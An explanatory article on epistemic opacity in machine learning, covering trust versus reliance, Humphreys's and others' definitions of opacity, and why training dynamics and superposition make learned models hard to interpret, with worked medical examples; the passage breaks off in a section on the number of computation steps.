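# Epistemic opacity in machine learning and its effect on trust and interpretation

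## What a learned model is and what it means to trust one

A machine learning system is epistemically opaque to the people who build or use it when they do not know everything that matters about how it reaches its outputs. Many systems that people now consult for a diagnosis, a credit decision or an answer to a question are opaque in this sense, because they learned their behaviour from data and nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked how this opacity affects people's understanding of such systems and their trust in them.

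### A formula and a network

A model, in this field, is a procedure that turns inputs into an output: a patient's measurements into an estimate of risk, say. Some models fit on an index card. Doctors use one called qSOFA at the bedside to spot patients whose infection may kill them. As *Comparative Prognostic Performance of qSOFA and SOFA in Emergency Department Patients* sets it out, a patient gets one point for breathing 22 or more times a minute, one for altered mentation (roughly, confusion or drowsiness) and one for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or below. Two points or more count as a warning. Written as a formula:

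score = 1 × (fast breathing) + 1 × (altered mentation) + 1 × (low blood pressure)

Each bracket is 1 if the patient shows the sign and 0 if not, and the three numbers in front, the coefficients, are the weights of the signs. An alert patient who breathes 24 times a minute and has a blood pressure of 95 scores 2. A nurse can see why, and can also see that at a blood pressure of 110 the score would be 1 and there would be no warning. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) singles out "what if" questions like this as a good use of scoring systems, and adds that such questions already become hard to answer when the points are numbers like 53.2 and −61.8.

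A neural network is also a formula that can be written out in full, but a person cannot follow it as they can follow qSOFA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a network as layers of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights play the same role as the three coefficients in qSOFA, and anyone who has the file can print them all. But a general-purpose model has billions or trillions of weights, and reading the first billion at one per second would take about 32 years. The reader would also learn little, because the network spreads what it represents over many units at once, so a single weight does not usually stand for fast breathing or anything else a doctor would recognise.

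A model learned from data can still be readable. *FasterRisk* (2022) presents a method for learning small whole-number scores from data, and the results look much like the point systems that people have drawn up by hand for a century. But a readable model can be a fairly weak guide, and a network that nobody can follow may predict well. A nurse can follow every step of the qSOFA score, yet *qSOFA is a Poor Predictor of Short-Term Mortality in All Patients*, a review of 27 studies of deaths in hospital with 380,041 patients, found a median AUROC of only 0.68. (AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half; guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1.) The definition of "altered mentation", one of the score's criteria, also varied between studies.

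### Training and language models

Training sets the weights. Developers typically start with random weights, feed in an example, and compare the network's output with the output they wanted. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats over a very large number of examples. Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the weights, so they cannot explain a particular weight the way the designers of a points system could explain a point.

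A model's output is what its last layer produces. For a model that sorts photographs, it might be a probability for each label. Developers train a language model to predict text. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-word answer takes several hundred runs. Training a model to predict text is called pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct. The public normally uses a larger system built around one or more models. For instance, GPT-5 was a model, and ChatGPT was the product that combined several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

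The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers want accurate and helpful answers, and that next-word prediction captures only part of that aim. Post-training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, although the writing is often all a user can judge on the spot.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers who study automation distinguish between trust, reliance and trustworthiness, though people often call all three "trust" in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it merits dependence for the task at hand. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a log of the answers that a user accepted and rejected, but to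 find out whether the system is trustworthy they have to test the system itself.

The distinction between attitude and behaviour draws heavily on *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers on AI advice still build on. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It places trust in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour unless something prevents it. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

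People also sometimes have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people took a system's advice despite their reservations about it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. They also criticise many studies for using the two words interchangeably, and note that some even call reliance a behavioural measure of trust.

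The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they held favourable attitudes towards AI or if the correction took extra effort. These two cases look the same in a log of accepted errors, but only the first has much to do with trust. Changing people's attitudes towards AI would do little to help when they accept errors to avoid extra effort.

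### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability on the task warrants, and undertrust is less. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See illustrate the two failures with cases from well before language models. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

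Two other terms from the same review are useful for AI. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with a system's capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, whatever their average level of trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system. It matters a good deal for general-purpose models, which can do well on hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. A single level of trust in such a model will be too high for some requests and too low for others.

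*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies this vocabulary to language models' hallucinations, which are false statements that the models produce in the same way as true ones. But it defines overtrust as excessive reliance, which again conflates the attitude with the behaviour. It is clearer to use "overtrust" for the attitude and "overreliance" for the corresponding behaviour, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) does. That paper treats overreliance as a consequence of excessive trust, which is probably too narrow, because effort alone affected reliance in the annotation experiment.

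### One hundred cases

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Ana accepts all 100 answers, including the 20 errors. Ben rejects 30 answers, 20 of which were correct, so he accepts 10 errors. Cara and Dev also reject 30 each, but Cara's rejections include all 20 errors and Dev's include none. Because the questions are yes/no, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

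| User | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Right decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Ben | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Cara | 70 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Dev | 70 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Ben, Cara and Dev have the same acceptance rate but very different results. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule for yes/no tasks. If the model is right *a*% of the time and the user accepts *r*% of its answers, with *r* between 100 − *a* and *a*, the share of right decisions can be anywhere from *a* + *r* − 100 to 100 − *a* + *r*. For *a* = 80 and *r* = 70, that range is 50% to 90%, with Dev and Cara at the two ends. An acceptance rate that matches the model's accuracy is no more reliable as a sign of good decisions, since a user who accepts exactly 80 of the 100 answers may make anywhere from 60 to 100 right decisions.

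Ben made 70 right decisions. Someone who rejected 30 answers at random would expect 62, so Ben can to some extent tell good answers from bad. He caught half of the errors and rejected only a quarter of the correct answers, but he would have made more right decisions by accepting everything. By the usual case-by-case definitions, set out by Raees and Papangelis, he over-relied ten times (accepting a wrong answer) and under-relied twenty times (rejecting a correct one). Whether his approach is worse than Ana's depends on how much harm an error does. If the answers were drug doses and a pharmacist checked every rejected one, Ben's approach would be better, because he lets through half as many errors.

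*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers therefore don't agree on a right acceptance rate. They judge reliance by whether the advice was correct, but this still doesn't distinguish reliance from agreement. If Ana worked out all 100 answers beforehand and happened to agree with the model each time, she did not rely on it. To separate the two, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide first, then see the advice, and then make a final decision.

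Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance only by how each case turned out. They define a person's level of reliance as the probability of going with the model when its answer differs from the person's own, and compare the person with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. They divide the person's shortfall into a loss from following the model too often or too seldom and a loss from following it on the wrong cases. Suppose Ana's judgement is worse than the model's and nothing she can see distinguishes the 20 errors from the correct answers. Then the best she can do is accept every answer, and calling her 20 mistakes overreliance would blame her for lacking information she had no way to get. Opacity matters here because seeing how the model reached each answer might have given her that information.

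### From opacity to overtrust

According to one common argument, opacity leads to overtrust because people who do not know how a model produces its outputs infer a mind behind them, with beliefs, intentions and perhaps feelings, and so trust the model more than they should. By the same argument, explaining how the model works would correct the mistake. Each of these steps is a claim about what happens to people and could fail even if the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

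People do not always attribute a mind to a system they don't understand. Few people know how a pocket calculator finds a square root, yet hardly anyone thinks it has beliefs. To test whether opacity leads people to treat a model as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (philosophers call this the intentional stance), researchers need to compare people who know more about the same system with people who know less. A survey showing that users who ascribe feelings to a chatbot also trust it more would not be enough, because it would not show whether ignorance of the mechanism contributed to the ascription or the trust.

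The claim that seeing a mind in a model leads to overtrust is just as open to doubt. A being with intentions can deceive, so seeing a mind in a model might make a user warier. People can also overtrust a system without seeing a mind in it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not need to think that the navigation system had intentions in order to leave it unchecked. Lee and See describe a more direct route, in which trust guides reliance whenever a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. They also hold that people respond socially to technology, so their account allows both routes, and an experiment would have to tell them apart.

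Experiments have not consistently shown that transparency helps users detect and correct a model's errors, though people widely assume it does, as Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) note in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. To help in the hundred cases above, an explanation would have to look different to the user when the model is wrong than when it is right. If it looked equally convincing either way, Ben would have no better idea which 30 answers to reject, and it might persuade him to reject none.

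## What epistemic opacity means

The most widely cited definition of epistemic opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. Scientists use simulations to predict things like future sea levels, and nobody can check all the calculations by hand. Humphreys asked how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Other authors have since applied his definition to machine learning, which it fits well in some respects and poorly in others.

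### Humphreys's definitions

Humphreys set out the idea in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. In a passage that Beisbart (2021) quotes in *Opacity thought through*, he calls the path from a simulation's initial state to its final state opaque because people cannot directly inspect and check most of its steps. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this can happen because the computation runs too fast for people to follow in detail or because no explicit algorithm links the inputs to the outputs.

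Five years later Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, extended the idea to processes in general and split it in two:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a knower X at a time t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

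In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a neural network that a company trained on past patients' records. The network uses a new patient's vital signs, blood tests and medical history to estimate the probability that an infection will kill them. For one patient, the estimate is 0.31.

The *process* here is whatever leads from that patient's data to 0.31. As San Pedro notes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, opacity is a property of processes, not of an algorithm or equation considered on its own. Training is also a process, and a person can know a lot about how the company trained the network but very little about how the network produced 0.31.

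The *knower* need not be human. Humphreys writes "cognitive agent" and, according to Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, had in mind the possibility of computer-based science that AI systems could follow and people could not. The *time* matters because people learn. A doctor who knows nothing about the network in March may know a fair amount by June, and the process is then less opaque to her even though it hasn't changed. The definition of essential opacity does not include a time because it concerns limits that the knower cannot overcome by learning.

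The remaining phrase, *epistemically relevant elements*, is the hardest to interpret. Humphreys adds only that relevance depends on the kind of process. His example is a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step to accept the theorem and another finds it too trivial to mention. He also leaves "know" undefined, as Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) point out in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*. Beisbart lists some possible meanings: knowing that an element exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. The company's engineers know that each weight in the hospital's network exists and can look up its value, but they generally don't know what it contributes to predicting which patients will die.

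### Missing some or missing everything

"Does not know all" is ambiguous in English. Let K(e) mean that X knows element e at time t. The phrase could then mean either of these:

- K(e) is false for at least one relevant element e.
- K(e) is false for every relevant element e.

The first reading is the right one. Humphreys illustrates his definition by saying that no human can examine and justify *every* element of the computation, which still allows someone to examine a great many of them. He also invites readers to construct their own definitions of "partially" and "fully" opaque, and a separate notion of full opacity would have little point if opacity already required total ignorance. On the second reading, the network would not be opaque to a patient who knew only that it takes her temperature into account. Kubyshkina and Petrolo build the first reading into their own definition, which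 divides an algorithm into input, procedure and output and counts it as opaque to anyone who lacks justification for at least one of the three.

A network is essentially opaque to people if they cannot possibly know all of its relevant elements, even if they can know any one of them. Anyone with the file can read any single weight, but nobody lives long enough to read a trillion. If the individual weights are the relevant elements, a network of that size is essentially opaque to human beings. If the relevant elements are coarser, such as the few signs that raised a model's estimate for a patient, the number of weights doesn't settle whether the network is essentially opaque, and researchers may yet find a way to learn those elements.

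Greif stresses that "essential" opacity refers to the limits of a given kind of knower, not to what anyone could know in principle. People can sometimes get around it by replacing the process. Humphreys grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists now have to solve step by step on a computer. The hospital could similarly replace the network with a short points score like qSOFA, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

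### One estimate and three people

According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers who develop explanation methods for AI implicitly treat opacity as an intrinsic property of machine learning systems, a by-product of their complexity. Humphreys instead defines it as a relation between a process and a knower, so the same model can be more opaque to one person than to another. Here are five things that could matter for judging the estimate of 0.31, with a plausible guess at who knows each.

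| Element | Patient | Doctor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which measurements the network takes in | no | yes | yes |
| The values that staff entered for this patient | no | yes | no |
| Whose records the company trained it on | no | no | yes |
| How the company laid out and trained the network | no | no | yes |
| Which signs, in combination, produced 0.31 | no | no | no |

The process is opaque to all three people because each lacks at least one element. It is most opaque to the patient, less to the doctor and least to the developer. San Pedro argues that Humphreys's definitions do not rule out such degrees, and that the degree of opacity varies with the person, the time and the process. The same holds for essential opacity, but study and better tools can reduce it only to a minimum set by the knower's nature.

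San Pedro does not say how to measure degrees of opacity, and the table shows why that is hard. The developer knows more of the elements than the doctor but does not know the values entered for this patient. If a nurse typed a blood pressure of 59 instead of 95, the doctor could catch the mistake but the developer could not. Counting the elements each person knows gives a ranking only if all the elements matter equally, which they rarely do.

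Opacity is relative to a knower even when no computer is involved. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how, during the French Revolution, teams of human calculators produced giant mathematical tables under a scheme devised by Prony. Each calculator needed to understand only her own step, so the whole process was opaque to her but, at least in principle, not to the mathematician who oversaw it.

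People often call a model opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart suggests taking this to mean opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability. That is a sensible default for discussing a technology in general, but a poor one for predicting what a particular patient will think of the machine that assessed her, since she knows much less than the average scientist.

### Sources and kinds of opacity

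Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they become useful. All three could affect the hospital's network. The company may refuse to disclose whose records it used, but a contract could change that. The doctor may receive the full code and be unable to read it, in which case a colleague who knows statistics could help. Disclosure and training wouldn't remove the third kind of opacity, because the company's own engineers have all the files and the relevant training and still can't tell what combination of signs produced 0.31.

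The essay on the division of labour singles out this last source as a variant of Humphreys's idea. That source is the best candidate for essential opacity. But the weaker definition covers all of Burrell's sources, because it requires only that the person lack the knowledge, whatever the reason. A system kept as a trade secret may be as opaque to the patient as an unreadable network.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks what a skilled user with full access might still not know, setting aside secrecy and technical illiteracy. She distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm (functional transparency), of how the code implements it (structural transparency), and of what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data (run transparency).

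For the hospital's network, the first needs a further distinction, which Creel makes for machine learning in general, between the learning algorithm and the rule that the network learned. The engineers know the algorithm because they chose it, but they don't know the rule that turns a patient's data into a risk estimate.

Failures in the code can be just as hard to see. Creel describes cosmologists who implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. If the hospital's software rounded ages in a way nobody intended, a person could know exactly which rule the network was supposed to apply and still be wrong about what it did.

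Run transparency matters because correct code can still give a bad result on a particular occasion. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that corrupt the data of telescopes on high-altitude balloons. In the hospital example, a laboratory might start to report a blood value in different units. The network and the code would be unchanged, but 0.31 would be wrong. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, so a company can publish its code without telling the doctor what happened to this patient's blood test.

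Greif summarises Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model works and not knowing what it has learned to represent. Suppose the hospital's network has learned that doctors order a certain blood test at three in the morning only for patients who worry them. An engineer could record every change to every weight during training and never notice this, while a researcher could discover it without examining the weights, by scrambling the test times in old records and seeing the network's accuracy fall. Boge describes particle physicists using a very similar method. They removed the information about one physical quantity from their data and measured how much worse the network performed.

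Boge's distinction partly overlaps with Creel's. Knowing that the network relies on the hour of the test is only part of knowing its algorithm, but it may be the most useful part for a doctor. She would realise that the estimate partly reflects her colleagues' worry and so is not the independent second opinion it appeared to be.

### From simulations to learned models

Some authors apply Humphreys's definition unchanged to machine learning. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* does so on the grounds that training adjusts too many weights for anyone to monitor, and that people cannot easily inspect the finished model to see how it works. This makes opacity mainly a matter of too many steps, but there are good reasons to think the number of steps is only part of the problem.

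Creel objects that opacity does not depend on how fast a computation runs or whether someone can trace it. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast for anyone to watch, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. Someone with the weights and the input could trace the response of every unit in a small network and still be unable to say why it classified an image correctly or how much each unit contributed.

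Beisbart makes the same point with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. Susan may know that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step, and that three other values were high one step earlier, without grasping that the variable rose because those values were high. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the steps had gone differently. If "know" means having the facts and having checked them, nothing is opaque to Susan by Humphreys's definition, even though she could not explain the result to a colleague.

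Beisbart therefore proposes a different definition, under which a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, having just set it up and applied it, find it difficult to know *and to understand* why its outcomes arise. Understanding includes being able to reason about nearby cases. For example, to understand why a climate model predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100, scientists would have to be able to say roughly what change to the model's assumptions would have given 0.32 instead. For the hospital's network, the equivalent question is how much lower than 0.31 the estimate would be if the patient's fever broke. A doctor could find out by entering a lower temperature. Beisbart considers this kind of reply for simulations and answers that rerunning a model can reduce opacity but does not show that there was none, especially when each run takes a lot of computation.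 His answer is weaker for the hospital's network, which takes very little computation to run.

Learned models differ from climate models in how their results can be explained. Beisbart distinguishes explanations of an outcome in terms of the hardware, the computations and the thing modelled. The first two are too detailed for any human to follow, but climate scientists can give the third by referring to the equations they wrote down for the atmosphere and the ocean. The engineers have the hardware and the computations, but nobody wrote down equations for the hospital's patients, so they lack a ready-made description of the thing modelled. This is presumably why Boge regards ignorance of what a model has learned as distinctive of machine learning.

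*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026), a University of Bern chapter, compares Humphreys's definition with the complaints of working scientists and commentators who call machine learning models opaque. One complaint is that a model's outputs are hard to predict accurately. Beisbart treats the complaints as symptoms and asks whether Humphreys's kind of opacity causes them. He concludes that this opacity applies to some forms of machine learning and is one of several causes. Another is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

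He sees two ways to define "opacity". It can cover all these difficulties, or it can refer only to one specific problem that does much to explain the others. The broad use is closer to how scientists talk, but the narrow use makes it easier to say what an experiment has changed, which helps in research on trust. For example, a user who reads a page about how a chatbot produces its answers knows more of the relevant elements than before, but she may still be unable to say how a different question would have changed the answer.

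### Is nearly everything opaque?

If missing one relevant element is enough for opacity, opacity seems to be everywhere. Kubyshkina and Petrolo accept this for software, since their definition makes the vast majority of the algorithms that people deal with every day opaque. The same reasoning applies beyond software. The essay on the division of labour quotes Adam Smith's remark that the number of people who help to supply a common labourer's belongings "exceeds all computation", and the doctor at the hospital could not say how the thermometer or the lift works. A term that applies equally to the network, the thermometer and the lift would not explain why only the network worries people.

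The usual reply is that relevance depends on purpose. Anyone can check a pocket calculator's square root by squaring it, so the method hardly matters for judging the answer. Someone who repairs calculators needs to know more. Humphreys notes a similar, long-standing question about scientific instruments: whether users have to know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real. The doctor has no quick way to check the hospital network's estimate. Whether the patient dies or recovers, that one outcome can't show whether 0.31 was a good estimate, and it comes after the doctor has acted on it. How the network reached the number therefore matters more to her than the calculator's method matters to its user.

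Beisbart objects that if relevance depends on what people happen to want to know, a process stops being opaque to anyone who doesn't care about it, and opacity becomes "a matter of arbitrary interests". He also sees a dilemma about the size of the elements. Scientists can often know the large elements that are clearly relevant, such as the state of a simulation at a given time. There are too many small elements to know, such as single additions, but it is doubtful that each of them is relevant.

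Both objections are much weaker if relevance depends on the decision being made rather than on anyone's curiosity. A patient who has no interest in the network still lacks knowledge that bears on whether her doctors should act on 0.31. Single multiplications seldom bear on that decision, but whether the network relies on the hour of her blood test does, and that is neither a large stage of the computation nor a tiny one. The stakes also matter. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that values other than the pursuit of knowledge shape the problem of opacity even when researchers' interests stay the same. A doctor who uses the estimate to decide whom to check on first can leave more unknown than one who uses it to decide whether to stop treatment.

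There is still a price to pay. On this view "the network is a black box" is an incomplete claim until someone adds for whom and for what decision. (Whether a good track record can make up for the missing knowledge is a separate question.)

### Secrecy, complexity, randomness and unpredictability

Secrecy is one cause of opacity and is easily confused with it, but neither guarantees the other. A company can publish all of a model's weights without the public learning much about how the model works. It can also keep a simple enough model secret from its customers while its own engineers understand it well.

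Opacity differs from complexity because it depends on the knower as well as the system. If the hospital showed patients only the word "warning" and hid the three-item qSOFA score behind it, a very simple process would be opaque to them. A process with a huge number of parts need not be opaque for a given purpose if people have a good higher-level description of it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise properties like temperature or turbulence. For someone who wants to know whether the water is hot, the temperature is more useful than the tape.

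Opacity is also different from randomness. A lottery is random, but its rules can be fully public. The hospital's network is opaque even though it gives the same output, 0.31, when it receives the same data twice. Language models are opaque and usually also random, because the software around the network typically picks each next word partly by chance. Developers can make the software always pick the most probable word instead, which makes the answers more repeatable but doesn't help the user understand where the probabilities come from.

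The difference between opacity and unpredictability matters most for research on how people react to machines. A system is unpredictable to a person who can't say what it will do next. A nurse who has seen the network's estimates for a thousand patients may guess the next one quite accurately without knowing how the network produces it. A system can also be unpredictable without being opaque. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours. A player can know all the rules and follow every step of a short run, yet usually can't tell in advance what pattern will emerge.

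How much the two notions differ depends on the definition of opacity. Under Humphreys's definition, the Game of Life need not be opaque to that player. Beisbart, by contrast, counts such simulations as opaque because people find it very hard to understand how their outcomes arise. He takes understanding to include the ability to work out what would happen in a slightly different case. But even on his account, a person can predict well without understanding, as the nurse does. An experimenter who programs a robot to act erratically therefore makes it harder to predict, but may not change what people know about how it works.

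## Why learned models are hard to understand

Learned models are opaque for several reasons, which arise at different stages between training and everyday use and call for different remedies.

### Nobody chooses the rule

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." For instance, the company that built the hypothetical hospital network never chose the rule that put one patient's risk of dying at 0.31.

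In each of the many small corrections that make up training, every weight changes as follows:

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the error)

The slope is how fast the error grows as that weight grows, and ε, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. A toy network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, with a target output of 6 when the input is 1. If the weights start at 1 and 2, the output is 2. If the error is the squared difference from 6 and ε is 0.05, the first weight rises by 0.8 and the second by 0.4, and the output becomes 1.8 × 2.4 = 4.32. If the second weight had started at 1, the first would have risen by only 0.5. Each correction depends on the other weights, which are changing too. The developer also hasn't specified where the weights should end up, and the pairs 2 and 3, 1.5 and 4, and −2 and −3 all give an error of zero.

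Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. *Prediction opacity* is not knowing which real-world patterns the trained model encodes. *Learning opacity* is not understanding how the weights changed during training, or why training showed the behaviour it did. They argue that training is a complex system, like the weather or a population of predators and prey, and they trace learning opacity to three properties of such systems: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to outside conditions (here, the training data).

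A formula from population biology shows how much a starting point can matter. The formula replaces a number *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Applied ten times, it turns 0.51 into about 0.53, but 0.52 into about 0.996. For neural networks, Stein and Raidl rely mainly on experiments that varied how the initial weights were drawn. In one, by Glorot and Bengio, changing only the range of the random initial weights shifted the error on new examples by as much as 12 percentage points.

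More direct evidence comes from Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network partway, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to send the two to different solutions, but later such a small change no longer had this effect. They trained the networks until both performed about equally well, so an accuracy score would not have shown that they differed. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports a chaotic early phase, after which the two networks disagree on some inputs.

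Even in the toy network, each weight affects the corrections to the others. According to Stein and Raidl, this feedback may be why researchers struggle to find a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network will develop. Researchers instead have to run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual pitfalls of statistics. Stein and Raidl also cite a study by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too slight for people to see, flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the training examples can also matter.

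Neither more access nor more expertise would remove learning opacity. Developers already have the algorithm, the data and every intermediate weight, and the leading experts still work largely by trial and error. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without the properties that make it opaque would be a different process. They suggest that reducing opacity by any means other than building interpretable algorithms from the start might be a "pipe dream".

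That seems too pessimistic. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that access is not the obstacle and that understanding "remains primitive", but they list regularities that hold despite the complexity. For example, if engineers scale a network in the right way, the best learning rate for a narrow version is close to the best for a much wider one. Image generators with different architectures can also produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. These regularities describe the overall course and results of training rather than single weights, and Stein and Raidl themselves call coarser descriptions a promising route. Research could therefore explain a good deal about training even if individual weights stay unpredictable, which would hardly matter to the doctor. Sensitivity also makes it hard to predict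 which rule will emerge, but researchers can still study the rule afterwards.

### What the neurons stand for

An engineer could ignore the training and look inside the finished network. The network would be easier to understand if each neuron, or unit, stood for one feature, meaning a property of the input such as fever. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons do work like this, but that they seem to be rare in large language models. More often the representation is *distributed*: each feature involves many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features.

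A layer with only two neurons can show the difficulty. Suppose it stores three features of a patient's record as pairs of readings, with fever as (1, 0), kidney disease as (−0.5, 0.87) and a blood test ordered at night as (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, spread evenly around a circle. When several features are present, the layer adds their readings together.

| Present in the record | First neuron | Second neuron |
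|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1 | 0 |
| Kidney disease | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Night-time test | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Fever and kidney disease | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Kidney disease and night-time test | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the engineer sees −0.5 on the first neuron, she can't tell whether the patient has kidney disease or merely had a blood test at night. Reading both neurons together distinguishes these two cases, but it can't distinguish a patient with all three features from a patient with none, because both produce the same readings.

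*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows for red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon then get the same pair of readings. But if no colour mixes more than two of the three, each pair of readings belongs to exactly one colour. The scheme works as long as few features occur together.

A later layer can recover the features by calculating how far the readings point along each arrow, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A patient with only a fever scores 1 for fever and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and setting negative scores to zero leaves just the fever. A patient with fever and kidney disease scores 0.5 for each of those and −1 for the third feature. The layer still detects both, but at half strength, because their arrows partly cancel, an effect researchers call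 interference.

Networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent nine times out of ten, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

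A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so a bigger network would not necessarily be easier to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the architecture determines the neuron axes while training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match. For example, two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fit into two neurons without interference, but each neuron responds to both.

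The table is readable because it has labels, which a trained network lacks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network's features are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from its activity or weights. Some of the features may not match any human concept. Humphreys called this kind of problem *representational opacity*. Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that people need further inferences to work out what a network's internal states refer to, and that often nobody knows which inferences to make. Humphreys and a co-author asked whether some of these representations are "permanently unknowable". Elhage and colleagues give a more hopeful example, in which a model that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that people don't understand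 at first.

Full access doesn't solve this, since the engineer could already see both neurons. Medical expertise helps her only once she knows which combinations of readings to look at. Research has made some progress, but Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a commercial language model in which the researchers, by their own rough judgement, got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Barez and colleagues add that several descriptions can fit the same behaviour, and that it isn't clear whether researchers should expect a single correct one.

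How much this opacity matters depends on the task. Ratti argues that a model nobody can interpret does little to explain how a cancer works, but that it can still sort tumours into types, because biologists can compare the types with clinical and laboratory measurements. The hospital could likewise compare thousands of estimates with the patients' outcomes, but the doctor could not learn from that comparison whether a night-time test had inflated this patient's estimate of 0.31.

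### Too many steps to survey

Even if every neuron were labeled, there would still be an enormous amount of computation to check. Suppose a language model has 100 billion weights, uses each of them once per run, and needs 400 runs to produce an answer. An engineer checking one multiplication per second would need more than a million years to check all 40 trillion.

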